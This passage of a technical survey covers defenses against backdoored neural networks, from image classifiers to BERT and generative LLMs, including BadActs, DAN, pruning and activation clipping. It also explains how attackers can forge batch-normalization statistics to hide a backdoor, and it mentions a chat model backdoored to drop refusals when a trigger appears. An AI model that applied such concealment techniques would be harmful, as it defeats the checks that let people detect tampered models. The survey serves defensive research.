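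Ten clean pictures were enough to repair the networks with BadNets, blended and clean-label triggers. So few can be enough because each picture gives the defender one value per position in each channel, and the method only has to estimate a mean and a variance. The method worked less well against Refool, whose trigger looks like a reflection in a window. On Tiny ImageNet, Refool's ASR was still 23.79% after pruning, compared with 1.60% or lower for the other six attacks. Zheng and colleagues suggest that clean and triggered pictures have more similar means and variances under Refool, which makes a mixture of the two harder to detect.

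### Entropy when the training data are available

A defender who has the poisoned training data, but doesn't know which pictures are poisoned, can look at the mixture directly. Zheng and colleagues' entropy-based pruning runs all the training pictures through the network and takes the largest value in each channel before the nonlinear function. It then rescales these values to mean 0 and variance 1 and computes their differential entropy,

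$$h=-\int p(z)\ln p(z)\,dz$$

where $p$ is the density of the rescaled values. Among all distributions with the same variance, the normal distribution has the highest entropy, about 1.42 at variance 1. A channel that reacts to the trigger has two humps, a large one for clean pictures and a small one for poisoned pictures, so its entropy is lower. For the example channel with 10% poisoning it would be about 0.79. The method removes channels with unusually low entropy for their layer.

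Entropy-based pruning reduced ASR to between 0.61% and 8.90% on CIFAR-10, performing about as well as the comparison with stored statistics. It needs no batch normalization, so someone who has the data used to fine-tune a transformer could try it on that model. It would work only if ordinary coordinates are close to normally distributed, which Zheng and colleagues assume for image networks based on observation.

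Comparing stored statistics has a weakness that these experiments don't test, because they leave out attackers who control the training. As Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, point out, batch normalization with fixed statistics only writes the original network in a different form. An attacker can therefore replace $m$ and $v$ with clean-looking values $m'$ and $v'$ and compensate in the learned parameters (ignoring $\epsilon$):

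$$\gamma'=\gamma\sqrt{v'/v},\qquad \beta'=\beta+\gamma\,\frac{m'-m}{\sqrt v}$$

The network still gives exactly the same output for every input, so the backdoor still works, but the mismatch is gone. The stored statistics are therefore good evidence when an honest party trained the network on a poisoned dataset, but weak evidence when the model file comes from a stranger.

### Folding the scale into the weights

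Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, look for backdoor channels without using any images. They reason that a small trigger can change the output only if some channels are very sensitive to their input. The Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity as the largest possible ratio of the change in a function's output to the change in its input.

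Once $m$ and $v$ are fixed, batch normalization multiplies each value by a constant and adds another. The multiplication can be folded into the weights $w_k$ of the convolution before it, which gives channel $k$ the effective weights

$$\tilde w_k=\frac{\gamma_k}{\sqrt{v_k+\epsilon}}\,w_k$$

Two channels with equally large weights can thus differ a lot in sensitivity. For example, a channel with $\gamma=2$ and a stored standard deviation of 0.5 has effective weights four times the original ones, while a channel with $\gamma=1$ and a standard deviation of 1 has unchanged weights.

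An upper bound on the sensitivity of channel $k$ in layer $\ell$ to the input picture is

$$\|\tilde w_k\|\prod_{i<\ell}\|\tilde W_i\|$$

where $\tilde W_i$ contains the effective weights of layer $i$ and the norm is the most that a set of weights can stretch any vector. The product is the same for all channels in a layer, so the defender only has to compare the values of $\|\tilde w_k\|$. The method removes channels that are more than three standard deviations above their layer's mean on CIFAR-10, and five on Tiny ImageNet. In a network with a BadNets backdoor, the channels that changed most when the researchers added the trigger mostly had high bounds too.

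Batch normalization may contribute to this pattern. Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026), in *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, found that networks with batch normalization fit deliberately mislabeled pictures more accurately than networks without it. In their analysis, the margin on such a picture grows faster at each training step by a factor that includes $(\gamma/\sigma)^2$, the square of the scale that Lipschitz pruning folds into the weights. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation in the batch. Most poisoned pictures are mislabeled, so the same effect could help networks learn backdoors, although Doan and colleagues didn't study triggers.

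Lipschitz pruning reduced average ASR from 98.72% to 2.81% on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy fell from 94.03% to 93.36%. On Tiny ImageNet, average ASR fell from 97.47% to 1.89%. For four attacks, the two papers by this team report the same accuracy and ASR before any defense, which allows a comparison of the ASRs afterward (in percent):

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | No defense | Stored statistics | Entropy | Lipschitz |
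|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target | 100.00 | 1.60 | 0.86 | 1.38 |
| BadNets, each class to the next | 93.89 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 1.06 |
| Blended | 99.62 | 2.71 | 2.24 | 1.90 |
| Input-aware | 97.91 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 9.88 |

Using no data weakens the defense only slightly here, except against the input-aware attack. Forged statistics wouldn't defeat Lipschitz pruning either, because the forgery doesn't change $\gamma/\sqrt v$. But the best cutoff depends on the architecture. It was about nine standard deviations for a VGG-16 network, which doesn't work for other networks, and a defender can't check the choice without images that contain the trigger.

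### Shifting activations back

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, reverse the trigger's effect on activations instead of permanently removing channels. They observed that a trigger moves the activations of different pictures in a similar direction, so the whole distribution shifts. (*PBP* (2024) describes a similar deviation in malware classifiers, so it isn't limited to images.) For a simplified two-class model with normally distributed inputs, they prove that the closer the triggered distribution gets to the clean one, the more triggered inputs the classifier assigns to their true class.

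Their correction applies this function to each neuron's activation $z$:

$$h(z)=\max\Big\{\min\Big\{\frac{z-a}{s},\,u\Big\},\,l\Big\}$$

It subtracts $a$, divides by $s$ and clips the result between $l$ and $u$. The subtraction helps where an upper bound doesn't. In the cat-and-truck example, a chessboard-like trigger raises four neurons from 1 to 4, and subtracting 3 returns them to 1.

The method needs an estimate of the trigger to calculate that it should subtract 3. For each pair of classes, a detector first searches for the smallest change that makes the network label pictures of one class as the other. An unusually small change suggests a backdoor and serves as the estimated trigger. The defender adds this trigger to clean pictures and adjusts the corrections until the activation histograms with and without the trigger match as closely as possible. If the network has batch normalization,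 the method changes the stored means and standard deviations. A ResNet-18 has fewer than 10,000 of these numbers, compared with about 11 million weights.

Subtracting 3 from the activations of an ordinary truck picture would do harm, so the correction doesn't apply to every input. The original network classifies each picture first, and the corrected network runs only if the original chooses a class that the detector has identified as a target. If the two networks disagree, the corrected label is used. In the single-target attacks, this rule still wrongly flagged between 11% and 20%, depending on the trigger, of clean pictures that the network had put in the target class or that truly belonged to it.

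For a chessboard trigger that changed pixels by 2/255, distribution correction with 100 clean pictures per class cut ASR from 96.85% to 1.27%, with a poisoned accuracy of 87.87%. At 3/255, the strength Wang and colleagues used, ASR after correction was 3.95%, far below the ASR that remained after MMBM and MMAC in their tests. The experiments differ in other ways, including the number of clean pictures, but the gap is large enough to suggest that knowing roughly what the trigger does helps a lot.

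The method worked less well against patterns that cover the whole picture more visibly. With a Hello Kitty image blended into every picture, ASR was 12.83% and poisoned accuracy was 62.52%. With a wave pattern, ASR was only 1.58%, but poisoned accuracy was 33.57%, so the network misclassified about 65% of the triggered pictures as something other than the attacker's target. Searching for a trigger also requires a list of classes. Yi and colleagues avoid this search in their text defense by modeling only the clean distributions, because they have no triggered examples to model when the trigger is unknown.

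### Penalizing movement toward the target class

In *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, Amula, Samavedam and colleagues (2025) estimate the direction in which a trigger moves pictures' activations, without needing the trigger itself. They represent each class $c$ by a prototype $P_c$, which is essentially the average activation vector of its clean pictures in a late layer. The direction from class $c$ to the target class $t$ is $V_c=P_t-P_c$. In their tests, this was close to the direction in which the real trigger moved pictures of class $c$, at least in the last layers.

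The defense trains the network further on clean pictures with an additional penalty. For a picture $x$ of class $c$ with activation vector $f(x)$, it computes

$$L_p=\|f(x)-P_c\|^2,\qquad L_s=\frac{\nabla L_p\cdot V_c}{\|\nabla L_p\|\,\|V_c\|}$$

and minimizes the usual classification error plus $\lambda L_s$, with $\lambda=10$. With respect to the activations, the gradient of $L_p$ points from the prototype toward the picture's own activation. $L_s$ is the cosine of the angle between this gradient and the direction to the target, so it is high when a picture deviates from its own class toward the target class. The finished network runs without any correction. Strictly speaking, this makes the method a way of repairing weights, although it uses activations to decide how to change them.

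Amula and colleagues tested it on triggers that can occur naturally in a photograph, which they call semantic triggers. They trained classifiers to recognize the faces of ten celebrities, using sunglasses, a face tattoo or a mask as the trigger. The sunglasses were real, and Snapchat filters added the tattoos and masks.

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
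|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 86.19% | 4.97% | 93.33% | 71.67% |
| Tattoo | 72.10% | 2.40% | 78.40% | 86.53% |
| Mask | 99.69% | 3.33% | 69.23% | 63.46% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same clean pictures left an ASR of 74.45% for sunglasses, so the penalty makes a difference. But clean accuracy fell by more than 21 points in that case, and the paper doesn't report poisoned accuracy, so we can't tell how often the network recognized the person wearing the sunglasses.

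The basic version infers the target class with a separate detector. Another version treats each class as the target in turn and does nearly as well on average, even when the trigger makes the model predict the next class after the true one. Both versions need classes to form prototypes.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Averages over a batch are awkward for text. Sentences differ in length, and Ba and colleagues note that batch normalization would need separate statistics for each position, including positions beyond the longest training example. Their alternative, layer normalization or LayerNorm, averages over the coordinates of one vector instead of over many examples. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives it in the form that transformers use. For a hidden state $x$ with $d$ coordinates:

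$$\mu=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d x_i,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d(x_i-\mu)^2,\qquad \text{LayerNorm}(x)_i=\gamma_i\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_i$$

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, argued that subtracting the mean is unnecessary. Their RMSNorm only divides by the root mean square:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i=\gamma_i\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d x_j^2+\epsilon}}$$

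It performed about as well as LayerNorm in their experiments and reduced running time by 7% to 64%.

In both formulas, the model computes the statistics from the current token, uses them once and discards them. Ba and colleagues stress that this computation is the same in training and in use, so there is no reason to store an average. The model file contains only the learned gain $\gamma$ and, for LayerNorm, usually the bias $\beta$. Poisoned training can influence these, like any other weight. But they aren't averages of activations, so we can't use a clean set to compute the values they should have.

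An example with four coordinates shows the difference. The first coordinate is the channel from the earlier example, with a stored mean of 2.8 and a stored standard deviation of 2.6 after 10% poisoning. The other three have stored means of 0, 2 and 0 and stored standard deviations of 1. The clean vector is (2, 0, 2, 0), and the trigger raises its first coordinate to 10. The example sets all gains to 1 and all biases to 0, and omits $\epsilon$.

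| | Clean (2, 0, 2, 0) | Triggered (10, 0, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | (−0.31, 0, 0, 0) | (2.77, 0, 0, 0) |
| LayerNorm | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (1.70, −0.73, −0.24, −0.73) |
| RMSNorm | (1.41, 0, 1.41, 0) | (1.96, 0, 0.39, 0) |

LayerNorm subtracts 1 and divides by 1 for the clean vector, but subtracts 3 and divides by 4.12 for the triggered one. RMSNorm divides the clean vector by 1.41 and the triggered one by 5.10. Only the batch-normalization row depends on numbers from training, so it is the only one where a defender could notice a mismatch without seeing a trigger. The stored mean and standard deviation are 2.8 and 2.6, while the clean values are 2 and 1.

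The example also shows that a defender who measures activations only after LayerNorm or RMSNorm could miss a change that is obvious before it. Batch normalization treats each coordinate separately, so the trigger's effect stays in the first one. LayerNorm and RMSNorm spread the effect to other coordinates. The third coordinate drops from 1 to −0.24 under LayerNorm and from 1.41 to 0.39 under RMSNorm, although the trigger changed only the first. Both methods also compress the large value. RMSNorm without a gain, for example, can't output anything above $\sqrt d$, which is 2 here. If a trigger multiplied the whole vector by ten, the output of either method wouldn't change.

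Lipschitz pruning doesn't transfer directly either. LayerNorm's learned gain can be folded into the next layer's weights, but its division by the standard deviation can't, since the standard deviation differs for every token. The derivative in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that LayerNorm's sensitivity depends on the standard deviation of the current input. A defender could still compare weight sizes within a layer, but those sizes would no longer give the actual sensitivity of each coordinate.

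### What a clean set can still provide

A defender can run clean text through a transformer and record the mean, spread and range of each coordinate in each layer. Yi and colleagues' defense for BERT, for instance, derives an interval for each coordinate from clean examples. The defender can also record the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ that LayerNorm computes for each token, which would reveal a trigger that enlarges the whole vector.

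Li and colleagues note that one can insert a batch-normalization layer between any two layers of a trained network. This would give the defender a shift and a scale to adjust, but the layer's statistics would come from the defender's own clean text, so they would contain no trace of the poisoning.

Without batch-normalization statistics, a defender can't compare what the model saw in training with what clean data look like. In the example, a clean set gives a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for the first coordinate whether or not the model ever saw the value 10 in training. The defender can notice that 10 is unusual once a triggered input arrives, but can't pick out the coordinate beforehand. If a trigger keeps every coordinate within its clean range, as the chessboard does in image networks, ranges alone won't reveal it even when a triggered input arrives. The defender has to create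 another basis for comparison, for example by comparing the suspect model with additional models.

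## Pulling hidden states into clean ranges in text classifiers

BadActs, a defense for BERT classifiers by Yi and colleagues, clips each coordinate of a hidden state to a range learned from clean sentences. In the original tests, it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 23.90% on average. It worked much better against rare-word triggers than against writing-style triggers. When another group ran it later, the average ASR was about 51%.

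### Why deleting words isn't enough

Earlier defenses tried to remove the trigger from the text. The best known, ONION, tests each word by removing it and using GPT-2, a small generative language model, to measure how much more natural the rest of the sentence becomes. It deletes words whose removal makes a big difference, such as "cf" in the middle of a film review.

If the trigger is a whole sentence, removing any one of its words changes little. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested ONION on SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. ONION missed 17.43% of the triggered inputs when the trigger was a single rare word, 41.34% when the attack inserted two rare words, and 100% when the trigger was a sentence.

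Styles and sentence structures are harder still to filter out because they contain no foreign words. One common syntactic trigger is a sentence that opens with a subordinate clause, such as "when the hero finally speaks, nobody cares". Every word belongs to the review, and deleting one leaves the structure in place. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, found that ONION cut the ASR of a rare-word trigger on SST-2 from 95.92% to 19.43%. ASR barely changed for a syntactic trigger (94.56% without ONION, 94.78% with it) or for biblical style (70.11% without, 71.09% with). ONION also lowered clean accuracy by about four to five percentage points, because it deletes unusual words from ordinary reviews too.

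AttDef instead removes words that contribute unusually strongly to the predicted label, whether or not they are improbable. But it still works by removing words, and in Yi and colleagues' tests, which included style and syntax triggers, it left an average ASR of 71.23%.

Yi and colleagues give two reasons for working with activations instead. Hidden states reflect syntax and meaning as well as individual words, so the same method could handle all of these triggers. Activations are also continuous, so a defense can move them slightly and leave most of the sentence's content intact, rather than having to keep or delete whole words.

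### DAN: distance from clean hidden states

Chen and colleagues had already shown that hidden states can reveal a trigger. Their method, DAN, only detects triggered inputs and doesn't correct them. It uses the hidden state of BERT's classification token from every layer.

The defender first computes the average hidden state of each class in each layer, using clean examples. Let $f_i(x)$ be the marker token's hidden state after layer $i$, $\mu_{i,c}$ the average for class $c$, and $\Sigma_i$ the covariance matrix, which describes how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. DAN measures the distance to the nearest class:

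$$M_i(x)=\min_c\,(f_i(x)-\mu_{i,c})^\top\Sigma_i^{-1}(f_i(x)-\mu_{i,c})$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives a deviation more weight in directions where clean sentences vary less.

To see where triggers are visible, Chen and colleagues computed the AUROC of this distance in each of BERT's twelve layers. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered input is farther from the clean data than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. These are some of their results for SST-2, in percent:

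| Attack | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 54.47 | 93.25 | 100.00 | 99.95 |
| Inserted sentence | 49.96 | 89.72 | 99.65 | 75.21 |
| Weight poisoning by Kurita and colleagues | 50.57 | 99.23 | 97.77 | 51.79 |
| Layer-wise poisoning | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.25 | 86.20 |

Every attack is almost perfectly detectable in at least one layer, but not always the same one. The last layer can be a poor choice, probably because a triggered negative review must resemble a positive one by then to get the positive label, so it may no longer look unusual.

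DAN therefore combines all the layers. It computes the class averages and covariances from 80% of the clean set, and the mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$ of the distances from the other 20%. Its final score is the largest standardized distance:

$$S(x)=\max_i\frac{M_i(x)-m_i}{s_i}$$

With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean validation inputs, DAN missed an average of 0.77% of triggered inputs across four attacks on SST-2. Averaging across layers instead of taking the largest value raised the miss rate to 8.34%, and using only the last layer raised it to 69.55%.

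DAN also kept working after the user trained the model further. It missed none of the triggered inputs when an attacker poisoned the model on restaurant and business reviews and the user then trained it on clean film reviews. It was less reliable on offensive tweets, where it missed 30.09% of triggered inputs under an attack that changes only the trigger word's input vector.

An attacker could try to hide the trigger by penalizing the distance between triggered and clean hidden states during training. Chen and colleagues tested this with three attacks, and DAN missed 1.48%, 10.16% and 0% of triggered inputs. The penalty reduced the distances overall, but in some layers the triggered inputs were still far from the clean data, and DAN picks out those layers by taking the maximum.

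These main tests used only inserted words or sentences as triggers. Yi and colleagues also tested DAN on style and syntax triggers, where its average AUROC was 86.09%.

### How BadActs detects a trigger

BadActs has a detector and a purifier. The purifier changes only the inputs that the detector flags, and all other inputs go through the original model. The detector has much in common with DAN, whose first author, Sishuo Chen, also co-wrote BadActs.

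For each coordinate $j$ in layer $i$, the defender computes the mean $\mu_{ij}$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_{ij}$ on clean examples. The detector then counts how many activations lie within three standard deviations of their mean:

$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\mathbf 1\big[\mu_{ij}-3\sigma_{ij}\le a_{ij}(x)\le\mu_{ij}+3\sigma_{ij}\big]$$

Here $a_{ij}(x)$ is the activation, $L$ is the number of layers and $d$ is the number of coordinates per hidden state. The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A low count suggests that the input contains a trigger.

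BERT-base, the model in the original tests, has 12 layers with 768 coordinates each, or 9,216 in total. If the activations were normally distributed, about 25 would fall outside their ranges on an average clean input, so the detector flags an input only if unusually many do. In practice, a few very large activations on clean text can inflate $\sigma_{ij}$ and make a range too wide to be useful.

Counting coordinates one by one ignores how they vary together. Suppose two coordinates have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean text, with a correlation of 0.9. DAN's squared distance is about 4 for the values (2, 2), which are fairly ordinary, and about 80 for (2, −2), which would be very unusual. The BadActs detector treats both pairs as normal because each coordinate is within three standard deviations of its mean.

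Even so, BadActs was the better detector in Yi and colleagues' tests, with an average AUROC of 95.80%. This may be because correlations are hard to estimate from a small clean set. DAN's covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries per layer, while BadActs needs only 1,536 numbers per layer. DAN also uses only the layer with the largest distance, whereas BadActs adds up small deviations across the whole network.

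Yi and colleagues don't state which token's hidden states they use. The detector has $L\cdot d$ neurons, which implies one vector per layer rather than one per token. That vector most likely comes from the marker token, since DAN uses that token and BERT's classification depends on it. For the purifier, it is unclear from the formulas whether the bounds apply only to the marker token or to every token in the sentence. If they apply only to the marker token, attention in the next layer can copy information about the trigger back into it from other tokens. Anyone reimplementing BadActs has to choose, and the choice could change the results.

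### How BadActs corrects the activations

The coordinates of BERT's hidden states can be negative, so BadActs adds a lower bound $l_{ij}$ to the kind of upper bound $u_{ij}$ that MM-BD uses, and clips each activation to this interval:

$$\bar a_{ij}(x)=\min\big\{\max\{a_{ij}(x),\,l_{ij}\},\,u_{ij}\big\}$$

The intervals should be as narrow as possible without changing what the model does on clean text. In the notation used for MM-BD, and leaving out constant factors, the quantity to minimize is essentially

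$$\sum_{x\in D}\big\|\bar g(x;l,u)-g(x)\big\|^2+\lambda\,\|u-l\|$$

where $D$ is the clean set, and $g$ and $\bar g$ are the logits before and after clipping. The main change from MM-BD is in the second term, which now narrows intervals instead of lowering upper bounds.

The detector and the purifier therefore use different ranges. The detector's ranges come directly from the clean mean and standard deviation. The purifier's ranges can be narrower for a coordinate that barely affects the logits and wider for one that the model depends on.

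### An example with five neurons

Suppose a film-review classifier had only five neurons, and its positive logit exceeded its negative logit by

$$a_1+a_2-a_3+a_4+a_5-6$$

The attacker's target label is positive. The table shows invented activations for a negative review, first without and then with the trigger.

| Neuron | Clean mean ± SD | Three-SD range | Learned interval | No trigger | Trigger | Trigger, clipped |
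|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ± 1 | −3 to 3 | −2 to 2 | −1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 ± 0.5 | −0.5 to 2.5 | 0 to 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −2 ± 1 | −5 to 1 | −4 to 0 | −1 | −7 | −4 |
| 4 | 0 ± 2 | −6 to 6 | −5 to 5 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 5 | 3 ± 1 | 0 to 6 | 2 to 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Without the trigger, all five activations are within their three-SD ranges and the margin is −6.5, so the model classifies the review as negative. With the trigger, neurons 1 and 3 leave their ranges, so the number of activations in range drops from five to three. The margin rises to 5.5, and the model classifies the review as positive. If the detector flags the input, the purifier clips neuron 1's activation to 2 and neuron 3's to −4. This lowers the margin to −0.5, and the model classifies the review as negative again. An upper bound alone would have missed neuron 3, because the trigger pushes its activation below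 its range.

Clipping to the three-SD ranges wouldn't have been enough here. With neuron 1 at 3 and neuron 3 at −5, the margin would still be 1.5 in favor of the attacker. The purifier therefore learns narrower intervals instead of reusing the detector's ranges.

Now suppose a different trigger changes neuron 1 to 2, neuron 2 to 2 and neuron 3 to −4. The margin is 1, so the attack succeeds. All three values are at the edge of their learned intervals but not outside them, so the detector still counts five normal neurons and clipping would change nothing. The chessboard pattern exploits the same weakness in image networks. A writing-style trigger changes many words a little, so it could plausibly have a similar effect on a text classifier.

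The intervals also don't distinguish between classes. A coordinate in a late layer might be near −4 for negative reviews and near 4 for positive ones. An interval that preserves the clean logits has to include both values, so a trigger can move the coordinate from −4 to 4 without leaving the interval. BadActs therefore has to correct the hidden state in earlier layers, where it still differs from the hidden states of clean inputs in both classes. The layer-by-layer results for DAN suggest that such layers exist, at least for inserted triggers.

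### Results in the original paper

Yi and colleagues tested BadActs on BERT-base with four datasets and four kinds of triggers: rare words, an inserted sentence, a syntactic template and biblical style. They poisoned 20% of the training data, which probably produces stronger backdoors than an attacker trying to go unnoticed could plant.

BadActs reduced average ASR to 23.90%, about a third of the ASR that remained with AttDef. Average poisoned accuracy was 73.71%, about 11 points below the 85.10% that models without a backdoor reached. ASR and poisoned accuracy add up to 97.61%, so when BadActs defeated the attack, it usually restored the correct label, unlike MMDF on the chessboard pattern.

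Clean accuracy averaged 93.10% with the detector and 90.71% without it, when the purifier changed every input. The detector preserves about 2.4 points of clean accuracy, but any triggered input it misses reaches the original model with the backdoor intact.

ASR differed greatly between triggers, which these averages don't show. On SST-2, it was 18.86% for rare words but 57.68% for biblical style. Some of the 57.68% must be ordinary mistakes, but clean models got only about 15% of triggered inputs wrong on average, so the backdoor accounts for most of the successes.

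For the syntactic trigger on SST-2, the paper reports 51.21% for both ASR and poisoned accuracy. SST-2 has only two classes, so the two numbers should add up to 100%, and one of them must be wrong. The paper's averages fit an ASR of 48.79%. Either way, the attack still worked about half the time. The same kind of trigger succeeded on only 11.84% of the news articles, so the result depends heavily on the dataset as well as the trigger.

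Yi and colleagues also tested an attacker who adapts to the defense and found a moderate drop in performance. Since they don't know why triggers cause abnormal activations, they can't rule out that a stronger attacker could avoid causing them.

### What other groups found

Two groups later ran BadActs as a comparison for their own defenses, also with BERT-base and 20% poisoning. Zhang and colleagues propose a method that uses a language model to reconstruct the trigger. Hu, Ding and colleagues, in *DUP*, first detect triggered inputs and then train the model to stop responding to the trigger. These are the attack success rates on SST-2 after BadActs, in percent:

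| Trigger | Yi and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 18.86 | 18.38 | 37.83 |
| Syntax | 51.21 (probably 48.79) | 82.30 | 42.08 |
| Biblical style | 57.68 | 56.84 | 45.55 |

Zhang and colleagues almost exactly reproduced the original results for rare words and style, but their ASR for syntax was far higher. Across three datasets, their average ASR was 51.06% with BadActs and 93.29% with no defense. Their results for news articles differ most from the original ones. With BadActs, the syntactic trigger succeeded on 57.24% of the articles and the rare-word trigger on 92.83%. The rare-word result is odd because the same attack succeeded on only 83.55% of the articles without a defense. Clipping might have pushed some articles toward the target label, or the implementation might have a problem. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the increase.

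BadActs did more damage to clean accuracy in Hu and colleagues' tests, leaving it between 71.35% and 82.40% on SST-2. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it was between 88% and 90%. Researchers have little reason to tune a competing method carefully, so neither set of results should replace the original one. But together they make the original average of 23.90% look optimistic.

Hu and colleagues also tested the detector separately, on four models and three datasets. Its average AUROC was 94.58%, compared with 84.05% for DAN, confirming the original comparison. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean inputs, the detector missed an average of 32.54% of triggered inputs. For BERT on SST-2, it missed almost no inputs with rare-word or inserted-sentence triggers, but it missed 60.20% of those in biblical style and 91.67% of those with the syntactic trigger.

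With a miss rate of 91.67%, the purifier would have little effect. If an attack succeeds on 95% of inputs and only about 8% of these are purified, ASR can't fall below about 87%. Zhang and colleagues report a similar 82.30% for syntax, so a strict threshold may explain their poor result. Hu and colleagues couldn't have reached their much lower ASR by purifying so few inputs. They probably purified many more, which would also explain the loss of clean accuracy. If so, much of the difference between the two results comes from how many clean answers the defender is willing to risk.

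Two of the four models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 with three billion parameters each, are generative language models, although the experiments used them only to classify text. The detector's AUROC for a rare-word trigger on Qwen was 94.21%, yet it missed 83.22% of the triggered inputs. Both numbers can be right because AUROC covers every possible threshold, while the miss rate depends on just one. If they describe the same inputs, most triggered ones must lie just short of the threshold. Flagging 10% of clean inputs instead of 5% would then have lowered the miss rate to a third of triggered inputs or less. This might be a good trade if flagged inputs are corrected rather than refused, since a wrongly flagged clean input still gets an answer.

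### No tests on generated text

Hu and colleagues applied the BadActs purifier only to BERT. No published work appears to test BadActs, or any other method that clips hidden states to learned intervals, on a model that writes open-ended text. The results for Llama and Qwen show that counting abnormal activations can work in models built for generation, but in those tests the models only had to choose one label from a short list.

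*Watch the Weights* (2025) comes close. It examines a chat model that an attacker backdoored by tampering with its training on human preferences. The model refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. To illustrate how hard it is to detect backdoors from activations, the researchers record the residual stream after every layer at the first token of the reply, for 313 harmful prompts and 313 harmless prompts with similar sentence structure. The BadActs detector similarly uses one vector per layer. However, the researchers don't clip the activations, and a single position at the start of a reply reveals nothing about a trigger that takes effect later.

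Purification methods for generative models mostly change the weights. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) defines purification as modifying a compromised model's weights, which excludes BadActs. *Plato's Form* includes a dataset of backdoored conversations and compares its method with several others, including pruning, fine-tuning and merging the model with a clean one. Such comparisons can show which weight repairs work on chat models, but not whether clipping would stop a harmful reply or leave an ordinary one readable.

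## Very large normal activations and what clipping does to them

Every defense that clips activations treats extreme values as suspect, which mostly worked for image classifiers. But most generative language models produce a few activations thousands of times larger than the rest even without a backdoor, and setting as few as four of these to zero can make a model useless. Clipping these activations can break the model, while bounds wide enough to leave them unchanged stop almost no triggers.

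### Massive activations and outlier features

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer's hidden states. For a short sentence, a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B has about 40,000 activations, at most four of them massive. In one example, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2.

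The positions of very large activations barely depend on what the text is about. In LLaMA2-7B they are always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the start token and at the first period or line break. LLaMA2-13B has them only at the start token. Mixtral-8x7B also has them at other delimiters and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of". In LLaMA2-7B they appear abruptly in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. Their size is also stable across texts, with the largest averaging 2,557 over 100 texts and a standard deviation of 141.

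An outlier feature is a whole coordinate that is large at many tokens, whereas a massive activation is one number at one token. Dettmers and colleagues described outlier features in 2022 while trying to run language models with 8-bit numbers. Sun and colleagues count a coordinate as an outlier feature if its magnitude exceeds 6 in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 texts. By this definition, LLaMA2-7B has 10 outlier features and LLaMA2-13B has 25, and none of them is a coordinate with massive activations. A defender who computes a coordinate's mean and spread will see an outlier feature in both, because its large values recur, but a value that occurs once per text hardly affects the mean.

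### How feed-forward blocks create them

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early feed-forward blocks add the extreme values to the residual stream. The middle layers add comparatively little to those coordinates, so the values persist. Near the end of the model, one or a few blocks cancel them by adding values of similar size with the opposite sign.

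A feed-forward block in these models computes two linear functions of the normalized hidden state, applies a smooth nonlinear function to one of them, multiplies the two results number by number and maps the products back to the residual stream. For the tokens with massive activations, the nonlinear function changes almost nothing, so the block's output is roughly quadratic in its input. In an affected coordinate $k$ it is close to

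$$F_k(\tilde h)\approx\lambda_k\,(s^\top\tilde h)^2$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalized hidden state, $\lambda_k$ is a large constant that depends on the weights, and $s$ is a direction of length 1 that is nearly the same for all affected coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, RMSNorm gives every hidden state a length of 64 (leaving out the learned gain). A token whose hidden state points exactly along $s$ therefore gets $4{,}096\,\lambda_k$, while a token at a cosine of 0.1 to $s$ gets only about $41\,\lambda_k$. This explains why so few tokens have massive activations and why the affected coordinates rise together.

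The start token points along $s$ because it can attend only to itself. Early attention layers therefore apply the same linear map to it regardless of the rest of the text, and this map turns almost any token toward $s$. In seven models, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Something similar happens to periods and line breaks, because several early attention heads attend mostly to the token itself at those positions.

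Other researchers also point to the feed-forward block as the main source of very large activations. In the ablations of *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), a model without the relevant block still developed raised values in its middle layers, but they faded instead of persisting.

### Attention sinks

In an attention head, each token has a query, a key and a value vector. The head's output at token $k$ is

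$$\sum_{i\le k}p_{k,i}\,v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the value vector of token $i$, and the weight $p_{k,i}$ depends on how well the query of token $k$ matches the key of token $i$. Softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so a head can't simply attend to nothing. When there is little to gain from the other tokens, trained models usually put most of the weight on the start token, which researchers therefore call an attention sink.

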